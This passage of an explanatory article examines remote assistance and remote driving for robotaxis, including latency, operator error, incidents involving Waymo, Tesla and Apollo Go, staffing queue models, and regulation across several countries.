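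All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. But it did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

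The companies' objection to raw counts is reasonable, because a cautious car may request help with many questions it could have resolved itself. It would be more useful to know how often a car could not continue without an operator's answer and how often that answer was wrong, but the letters give neither number.

### Advice, nudging and remote driving

Sometimes a car cannot carry out good advice because its software will not move at all. Waymo and Tesla have both built tools for this, but Tesla's gives the remote person much more control:

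| | Waymo's ordinary advice | Waymo's nudging tool | Tesla's remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Answers a question or suggests a path | Prompts the car to creep forward at fixed steering angles | Controls the car directly |
| Top speed | No separate limit, because the car drives itself | 2 mph | 10 mph |
| When it is available | When the car asks | When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road | As a last resort, with the car at 2 mph or less |
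| Known use | Routine | None outside training, as of February 2026 | At least three occasions, all of which ended in crashes |

A car needs about 11 seconds to travel 10 metres at 2 miles per hour, a long time in a motorway lane, but just over two seconds at 10 miles per hour. The advantage of Tesla's approach is speed. Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, told Markey that it avoids the wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move the car.

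Tesla's staff can also send smaller commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a system reboot. Before accepting direct control, the car checks its connection quality and the health of its systems. It limits both speed and acceleration.

### What latency does

Latency is the delay between an event at the car and its appearance on the remote person's screen, or between a command and its arrival. The figures that the companies gave Markey's office are one-way delays. The distances below show how far a car travels in that time:

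| Company | One-way delay | At 10 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 0.4–0.6 m | 2.9–4.1 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 4.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 5.8 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 7.3 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m | 9.7 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 14.5 m |

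Motional's delay in sending commands to the car is only 80 milliseconds, probably because a short command needs much less data than video. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay, which matters more for Tesla because its staff can drive the car remotely.

A remote driver experiences the delay twice, once while the picture travels out and again while the command travels back:

distance before the car responds = speed × (delay out + reaction time + delay back)

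If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way and the remote operator takes one second to react, the car begins to brake 1.5 seconds after a hazard appears. At 65 miles per hour, it travels 44 metres in that time, compared with 29 metres if an equally quick driver were on board. At 10 miles per hour it travels 6.7 metres, and at 2 miles per hour, 1.3 metres. A low speed limit therefore removes most of the danger that comes from delay.

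Delay also makes steering harder. If the car drifts left, a remote driver steers right until the picture shows the car in the middle of the lane. By then, the real car has passed the middle, so the driver has to steer back. With a long enough delay, these corrections can make the weaving worse. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for advice.

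Network delay matters much less when an agent advises a stationary car. Traffic cones stay put, so a picture of them that is a quarter of a second old is as useful as a new one. Other road users keep moving, but the agent's thinking time matters far more than the network delay. A cyclist riding at 15 miles per hour covers 1.7 metres in 250 milliseconds, and about 34 metres if the agent takes five seconds to decide. Even an instant connection would leave most of the delay, so the car has to check that the path is clear at the moment it moves. Christopher Nalevanko, the general counsel of Zoox, told Markey that the company's robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality.

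Losing the connection altogether is a bigger problem than a short delay. Several companies said their cars would then pull over or stop safely by themselves. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without the guidance it requested. A car that has stopped because it cannot tell which lane is closed may not be able to find a better place to wait.

### What an agent can take in

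The experiments on supervision showed that people who continuously watch a machine get bored and miss things. Waymo avoids this by having agents wait for requests instead of watching particular cars, but each agent then starts with no idea of what happened before the request.

In the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were. They were watching a screen, so the result may apply to remote agents at least as well as to drivers. Waymo's average exchange takes only seconds, so its agents probably answer many questions without a full picture of the traffic. A partial picture may be enough to tell which lane a row of cones closes, but it is hardly enough to judge whether it is safe to pull out.

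Koopman estimates, though not from an experiment, that a person would need perhaps 45 seconds or a minute when the situation in front of the car is chaotic. Remote staff also cannot feel the car bump over something or tell which direction a sound comes from, and video is often poor at night.

Shift lengths and breaks vary widely between companies. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and its shifts last less than eight hours. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Mackworth's findings on vigilance may not apply to specialists who respond to alerts instead of watching continuously, but they are a reason to test the effects of long shifts.

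None of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate for its agents. Motional said that its remote staff had never contributed to a crash or near miss, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests they had handled. To show with 95% confidence that agents give a wrong answer less than once in 10,000 questions, a company would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no mistakes. Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample, so it could probably publish an error rate. The reviewers would have to watch what happened after each answer, because the video the agent saw may have been misleading.

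Waymo judges agents on speed as well as accuracy. Speed matters when a car is blocking a road, but in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman imagines a tired agent who presses "proceed" because a call-centre timer is running out. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This should keep careless agents away from live cars, but it may discourage them from reporting their own errors.

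### The school bus in Austin

A remote operator's wrong answer can make a car abandon a correct decision. This happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

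A school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, another car drove past. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

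Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Neither seems likely to explain this mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and a stationary bus would have looked much the same a fraction of a second earlier. The wording of the question the agent answered may matter more. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which part of the car's interpretation the agent disputed. Other drivers' ignoring the bus may also have made the scene look normal.

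The car had evidence of its own, because something had made it stop. Suppose that its software gave a probability p that the bus was loading, and that agents answer such questions wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If the software is 90% confident that children are boarding a bus, and remote agents are wrong 1% of the time, there is still about an 8% chance that children are boarding after an agent says they aren't. If agents are wrong 5% of the time, the chance is about 32%. These inputs are invented, since investigators have not published how confident the software was, but they show why one fairly reliable person should not automatically overrule strong evidence. Even an 8% chance of driving past a bus while children are boarding is too high when the alternative is a short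 wait.

The car could also have kept checking the bus's stop arms after it received the agent's answer. The arms were still out as it approached, so a simple rule could have held it in place until it detected that they had folded in or that the bus had left. If the software could not recognise stop arms reliably, the car could have asked a second agent. A rule to wait would sometimes strand a car opposite a parked, empty bus, and Waymo would then need a senior agent to release it.

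The software had a known problem with school buses. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars a month earlier to update it. Austin's school district reported another incident two days after this one, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more, on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

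The bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. The January incident might never have appeared in federal crash reports, because there was no crash.

### The red light in San Francisco

In the red-light case of January 2024, a moped rider who had the right of way fell and slid after the Waymo car acted on the agent's wrong answer. Koopman presumes that the rider was reacting to the car, and he knows of no reported injuries.

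A car that can't determine the colour of a traffic light can use other clues. Its light is probably red if traffic on the crossing road is moving steadily through the junction, or if cars in the next lane are waiting at the line. The software could reject a remote operator's answer of "green" until the cross traffic had stopped, though this would not help on an empty road at night.

The car could also have checked for approaching vehicles, whatever colour the light was. That is harder than checking for a wall. A moped at 30 miles per hour covers about 54 metres in the four seconds a car might take to cross, so the software has to detect it while it is still far from the junction and predict that it won't stop. The companies say their cars reject dangerous advice, but this depends on predictions like this one.

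### Tesla's three crashes

In Tesla's crashes, the remote person was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes all three, using the company's own reports to the federal safety regulator:

- **Austin, July 2025:** The car would not move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
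- **Austin, January 2026:** The safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.
- **Houston, May 2026:** The car was on a dead-end road. While recovering it, the remote driver went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

No one was hurt in Houston, and the damage was minor. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in the two Austin crashes, the safety monitor was behind the wheel and there were no passengers. The monitor's presence did not prevent either collision, perhaps because the monitor assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle.

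Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true no matter how good the remote drivers were, because crash reports include only collisions. Three crashes would be alarming if there had been 100 interventions but not if there had been 100,000, and Tesla has not disclosed the total.

The crashes show that limiting speed is not enough to prevent them. Delay may have contributed, but a car at 8 miles per hour travels only 0.9 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the more basic problem may have been a poor view or a bad decision.

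A fence and a barricade are ordinary obstacles that a car's own sensors should usually detect. A safety filter like those on robot arms could let the remote driver steer but stop the car before it touches anything. Tesla does not mention such a check in its description of its safeguards for remote driving. However, remote drivers often take over because the software has wrongly detected an obstacle, and a filter that relied on the same mistaken perception would keep the car stuck. To avoid this, the filter could let the driver override it for a short distance at walking pace. This design would not have protected the car in Houston, where the stump may not have been visible to either the remote driver or the cameras.

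### When remote help worked

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles, and the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour before it braked. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb, while the car stopped in its lane. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl had minor injuries.

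The agent could not have prevented the collision, but the order of events afterwards was right. The Santa Monica car stayed still while someone called for help, and it moved only when a person told it where to go. The Cruise car in 2023 alerted its operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. Waymo's design also lets a car pull over after a collision without an operator's confirmation, but the Santa Monica car seems to have been more cautious. That caution was necessary because pulling over before anyone knows where a pedestrian is can repeat Cruise's mistake.

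Remote staff can also help someone at the scene take control. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting, a police officer scanned a QR code on the car with a phone and reached Waymo's staff. The officer got into the front seat about 30 seconds later, according to Axios, then needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The procedure worked, but a delay that long may matter to someone with a gunshot wound.

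### Six roles for people

Public debate usually sorts remote staff into "drivers" and "assistants". Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, a piece he published with the journalist Junko Yoshida, proposes six roles instead. People can perform each of them on site or remotely:

| Role | What the person does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the machine's movement | A Tesla employee steering a car from a distance |
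| Supervisor | Watches the machine and intervenes without being asked | A safety driver |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | An agent who says whether a light is green |
| Responder | Sorts out an open-ended problem that the machine cannot handle | An agent who calls 911 after a crash |
| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | An agent waiting for the next request |
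| Maintainer | Inspects, repairs and charges the machine | A technician who decides whether a fault should end a trip |

A supervisor is responsible for noticing hazards, while a decider relies on the machine to detect them and is responsible only for answering its requests, such as a request to confirm whether a path is clear. A decider becomes a responder when the machine needs to be told what to do next.

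One person can fill several roles, but each requires different skills. Someone who is good at identifying traffic lights quickly may be much worse at working out whether a pedestrian is under a car.

### Is assisting a kind of driving?

The industry's position, set out in a best-practice document by a group of companies called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, is that remote assistance cannot include safety-critical functions such as driving. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it follows the consortium's practice. The audit supports Waymo's use of the term "assistance", but a remote assistant can still cause a crash.

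Koopman replies that a person whose answer changes what the car does shares responsibility for the result, and that the company would have no reason to ask if the answer changed nothing. He also argues that recognising a traffic light or a school bus is part of the driving task, so an agent who does this for a car is performing some of that task.

The second half of this dilemma leaves out other reasons a company might ask, such as collecting training data or recording a second opinion that it would use only in some cases. But in Austin the car stopped, sent a query, and drove on after the reply, which fits Koopman's account much better than the idea of harmless advice.

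Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, compares the agents to air traffic controllers because the agents guide the vehicle without steering it. The comparison is good, but agents still bear responsibility. A controller who clears two aircraft to use the same runway at the same time has made a safety-critical mistake without touching either set of controls. Air traffic control therefore has strict rules about training and working hours.

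In his earlier essay on remote drivers, Koopman suggested that any assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. He now thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether an operator is a driver or an assistant, and would instead set duties for each role. This seems more practical, because an operator who only makes decisions needs clear video and enough time to answer, but would gain little from a steering wheel.

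### Who is answerable in Britain, Germany and France

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places most duties on companies. One company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. If the car can travel without anyone in charge on board, it also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The same company may hold both roles.

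Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A remote supervisor ready to press a stop button would therefore disqualify a car, but an agent who only responds to its requests for help would not. The British government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit direct remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible.

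Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for cars that drive without anyone on board in charge. This person must be able to switch off the automated driving remotely and approve alternative manoeuvres that the car proposes. If the car enters the minimal risk condition, the technical supervisor must contact the passengers. The technical supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, so the role is closer to Koopman's decider and responder than to his supervisor.

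The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must ensure that someone performs these duties. The keeper is also liable for crash damage, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or establish whether the software or the technical supervisor made the mistake. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor.

France requires anyone who intervenes remotely to have official authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the transport ministry. The rules distinguish operators, who intervene, from supervisors, who check that the operators follow the procedures.

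### The American proposals

American law is much less settled. A person injured in a crash can try to show that someone failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or that the vehicle was defective (product liability). Proving a defect in complex software can require expensive experts. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida interviewed a lawyer, Gallun, about remote driving. If a statute names the remote driver as the vehicle's operator, courts can apply the usual rules for negligent drivers and their employers. It is less clear what courts should do about an agent who gives a wrong answer but does not drive.

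Koopman gives the example of Oklahoma, which treats the automated driving system as responsible for breaking traffic rules. He argues that if a foreign agent's careless answer led to a death there, "literally nobody" would be responsible. That overstates the problem in civil law, since the family could still sue the company over a defective product. But proving a defect is much harder than showing that a driver ran a red light, and prosecutors would have trouble reaching an agent abroad.

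He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its software is driving, even if the software is following bad advice. He advises against putting the main responsibility on agents, who could become a moral crumple zone. He still wants states to require driving licences, training records and logs that identify who handled each request, and to require that remote staff be within reach of local courts. Waymo's centres in the Philippines would not meet the last condition, though the Austin mistake was made in Michigan.

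In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for latency, location and qualifications, along with reporting requirements. On the same day, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the industry's remote operations. The reporting requirements would probably do the most good, because nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate without knowing the number of requests. A latency limit makes sense for remote driving but would do little to prevent wrong answers to stationary cars.

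So far, NHTSA has moved towards voluntary guidance. On 31 July, it opened a consultation on updating its existing advice, the first update since 2017 according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" as a possible chapter. NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and comments are due by 31 July 2027. It is also working on binding performance requirements for automated driving, but its summary of that work in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) does not discuss remote staff. In June, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

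States could act sooner, but Congress may limit what they can do. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a national pilot programme that would override some state laws, so that companies do not face different rules in each state. Depending on its wording, such a law could block the state licensing and training requirements that Koopman recommends, even if no federal equivalent exists yet.

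Regulators have not agreed on terms for remote support. In October 2026, Britain proposed that the UN's working group on automated driving distinguish remote driving, remote assistance, fleet management and remote termination, which disables the automated driving until someone lifts the block. The British paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for how a car must behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

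## How many people a fleet needs

Remote support can fail to arrive simply because every agent is busy. The number of agents a fleet needs depends on how often its machines need help and how long each request takes. Robotics researchers combined these two quantities into a formula for fan-out, the number of machines that one person can handle:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

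Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The "+ 1" counts the machine the person is currently helping. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the formula to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003.

If a robotaxi needs 30 seconds of help every half hour, its neglect time is 1,770 seconds, so one agent could handle 1,770/30 + 1 = 60 cars.

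### Why sixty cars are too many

An agent with 60 cars would never have a spare second, and the formula works only if the requests arrive one after another with perfect spacing. In practice, two cars will sometimes ask at once, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting to the formula:

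machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robotaxi waits 30 seconds on average before an agent starts on its request, the answer falls from 60 cars to about 30.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the participant changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Including the time drones spent waiting for the participant lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Drones waited mostly because the participant had not noticed that they needed attention. Even in a highly automated version, which should have nearly eliminated queues, including the waits lowered the number by 36%.

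A robotaxi requests help itself, so the agent does not have to notice the problem. This mostly removes the largest source of delay in that experiment. Requests can still queue, however, and constant work still strains the agent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the agent below that level would mean assigning 42 cars instead of 60.

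Measured fan-outs are much smaller than either number, because the robots in the experiments needed instructions far more often than a robotaxi does. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about 8 per person. In the roadworks experiment in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), stopped cars waited longer as one operator received more requests. The wait also depended on the design of the operator's screen, and was shortest when the operator planned a path for the car and longest when the operator guided its trajectory. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes that the older fan-out models are generally too optimistic.

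### A queue with 70 agents

Robotaxi companies pool their agents, so a call centre is a better model than a formula for one person. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per agent.

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask for help, so the following example assumes two requests per car per hour, each taking an agent 30 seconds. That rate is probably high. Across the fleet, it would come to about 2.5 requests per ride, since Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week.

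With these assumptions, the fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, or 100 a minute. The average number of busy agents, a, is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes:

a = 100 × 0.5 = 50

The other 20 agents are spare capacity for the moments when several cars ask at once. The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a request has to wait. With c agents,

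P(wait) = X / (Y + X)

where

X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

In words, Y adds up the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one agent is free, and X does the same for the situations in which nobody is. The probability of waiting is therefore the share of the time that every agent is busy. The average wait, counting the requests that do not wait at all, is

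average wait = P(wait) × time per request / (c − a)

The results for 70 agents show how suddenly a queue can deteriorate:

| Requests per car per hour (assumed) | Agents busy on average | Requests that wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| 2.4 | 60 | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 2.72 | 68 | 74% | 15 seconds |
| 2.8 or more | All 70 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

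A 20% increase in requests would have little effect, but at 40% the agents can no longer keep up. If requests triple, 300 arrive each minute and the agents can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by about 160 a minute.

The queue's growth slows over time because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If every request forces the car to wait, about 1,000 cars are stuck after ten minutes, and the number levels off at just over half the fleet. By then, a new request waits about 11 minutes for an agent. Once conditions return to normal, the agents need about 24 more minutes to clear the queue.

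### When requests arrive together

Erlang's formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a double-parked van in Phoenix has nothing to do with roadworks in Los Angeles. But during a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem within minutes. The blackout makes the cars need help and also makes help scarce, which is another form of common-cause failure.

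*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre where requests arrive in batches. In the system it describes, each car in difficulty sends many simulated scenarios to many people at once, but the mathematics applies to any burst of requests. In its model, the number of staff needed grows more slowly than the arrival rate of batches, but in direct proportion to their size. A manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will therefore hire too few people.

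The reason is that batches leave the average workload unchanged but make it vary far more. If requests arrive in batches of n and the average number of busy agents would be a, the standard deviation of the workload is

√(a × (n + 1) / 2)

When a = 50 and requests arrive one at a time, the standard deviation is about 7. When they arrive in batches of 40, perhaps because 40 cars reach traffic lights that are out at the same moment, it is 32. To cover two standard deviations above the average, the company needs 64 agents in the first case and 114 in the second, even though the number of requests per hour is the same.

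Daw and colleagues still concluded that remote support would need far fewer people than using safety drivers, even with 2018 technology. That is almost certainly right as an average over the year, but it is less reassuring about the worst evening of the year, when stranded cars do the most harm.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described its response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The times below come from that filing, except the time of the mayor's text message, which comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

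| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights failed, and Waymo's cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests to confirm that it was safe to cross rose far above normal, and answers slowed down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine |
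| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still off |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The trouble came from cars waiting for an agent to confirm a crossing.

Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were nearly two stoppages per car on average, and some cars stopped repeatedly. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, evidently mistook stoppages for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That cannot be right, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city.

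Waymo adds that some of the stoppages were caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, not dark signals. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours in total. Waymo has not published the actual durations.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA. A few of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Tow truck operators told Axios that they had spent hours towing Waymos (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

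At least three cars directly obstructed emergency services. SFCTA reports that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The number of cars that emergency crews had to move themselves is disputed. Waymo knows of two, but Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the company.

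The crews also had trouble getting through to Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, contrasted this with the 30 seconds the law requires. The mayor got through almost at once by contacting the company's executives directly, but a fire captain can't do that. Both the hotline and the agents who help the cars were overloaded when the city needed them.

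### Why the queue built up

Soon after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo attributed what happened to the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second confirmation, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, or less than an hour for each of 70 agents. The agents also had other cities to serve, and many requests came in a burst after 5 p.m. Even so, it is likely that the requests took much longer than 30 seconds each, that only some of the agents could answer them, or that the queue was badly organised.

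Bryant Walker Smith raises the last possibility as one of several explanations, all of which he calls speculation. He has noticed that companies in the industry are bad at sorting and assigning requests when they get more than they can handle, and he warns that a bad method can make delays spiral. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Responding to a help request from a car in the middle of such a jam achieves nothing until the car in front has moved, and an agent who sees only one car at a time can't tell which to release first.

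Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the number of requests, the number of agents on duty and the distribution of waiting times. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo withheld even the number of stoppages at a meeting with its regulator on 9 January and disclosed it three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

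### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives 8:57 p.m. as the time of the first report to the police. The official police statement establishes only a few facts, and the rest comes from witnesses, local media and outside experts:

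| Question | Official police statement | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How many cars stopped? | "Multiple" | At least 100, according to a traffic officer in a video; 80 to 100 in a later commentary |
| Why? | A suspected system failure | A network fault that cut the cars off from Baidu's computers |
| Was anyone hurt? | No | Videos appear to show other vehicles running into stationary robotaxis |
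| How long were passengers stuck? | They got out safely; no times given | Nearly two hours in some cases |

Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports the traffic officer's estimate and the two-hour waits. The passengers could open the doors, but some were on elevated roads with fast traffic on both sides and did not dare to get out.

The network explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), passenger Lu Guanggu says that after about 30 minutes a recorded voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as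 fact that losing the link made the cars stop automatically where they were. However, Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The city had promised in April to release its findings.

The help line in the cars failed some passengers but not all. One told reporters that the system cut off his emergency calls each time he pressed the button, and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Another pressed the same button and reached an agent in just over ten seconds. The agent blamed the network, offered a refund and let the passenger leave. This pattern fits an overloaded call centre better than a complete loss of communication, but a patchy network could also produce it.

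Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. It could evidently still drive, so it might have reached a safer place much earlier if its software had let it move without permission. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car loses its connection, but when a hundred cars stop on a city's ring roads at the same time, there are too few people to fetch them.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for automated driving nationwide because of the fault at Apollo Go, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies across the industry could not add cars, start new tests or expand to other cities. Permits resumed in July, after about three months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*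 (San Vicente, 2026), and Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts in early August.

More agents might have helped in San Francisco, where the cars could still receive answers, but would have been of little use in Wuhan if the link had failed. According to 凤凰网's July commentary, the version of China's new national standard submitted for approval requires a car to handle an unstable connection on its own.

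### Three cars per person or forty-three

Some Chinese cities set a minimum number of remote staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises the rules, though it warns that its author used language models to help compile it and that readers should consult the official texts. The last column shows how many people a fleet of 3,000 cars would need on duty:

| Rule or practice | Cars per person | People on duty for 3,000 cars |
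|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, default (Article 20) | 1 | 3,000 |
| Shanghai, with official approval | Up to 3 | 1,000 |
| Jiangmen (Article 10) | Up to 3 | 1,000 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | 70 |

Filling one post around the clock takes a little over four full-time employees, so a fleet of this size would need about 4,200 people if each agent on duty covered three cars, and about 300 at Waymo's ratio. If an agent costs $30 an hour, a figure assumed for illustration, this adds $10 to each car's hourly running cost at three cars per agent and 70 cents at Waymo's ratio. At Shanghai's default ratio, the company saves nothing on labour compared with an ordinary taxi.

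However, these ratios are for different jobs. Shanghai and Jiangmen regulate "remote safety officers", whose title suggests that they watch over particular cars, and Shanghai's rules cover testing and demonstration. Waymo's agents only answer questions. Someone who answers one short question at a time can serve dozens of cars, while someone who has to watch continuously can perhaps manage three and will probably still miss things, for the same reasons that safety drivers are poor supervisors.

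A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it doesn't measure how quickly cars get help. Two companies with 43 cars per agent could perform very differently if one's cars request help ten times as often. A company that improved its software would also still need the same number of agents per car. A regulator could instead require that, say, 99% of requests from cars stopped in traffic be answered within 15 seconds, including during emergencies. The company could meet that standard by hiring more agents or by building cars that need help less often.

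Shanghai's 15-minute limit for sending someone to an immobilised car (Article 15) comes closer to this. A company can easily meet it for one car, but if 100 cars stop at once, it needs roughly 100 people ready to leave, unless one crew can deal with several cars nearby. A response-time rule can therefore require far more staff than a ratio, but only from companies whose cars are likely to fail together.

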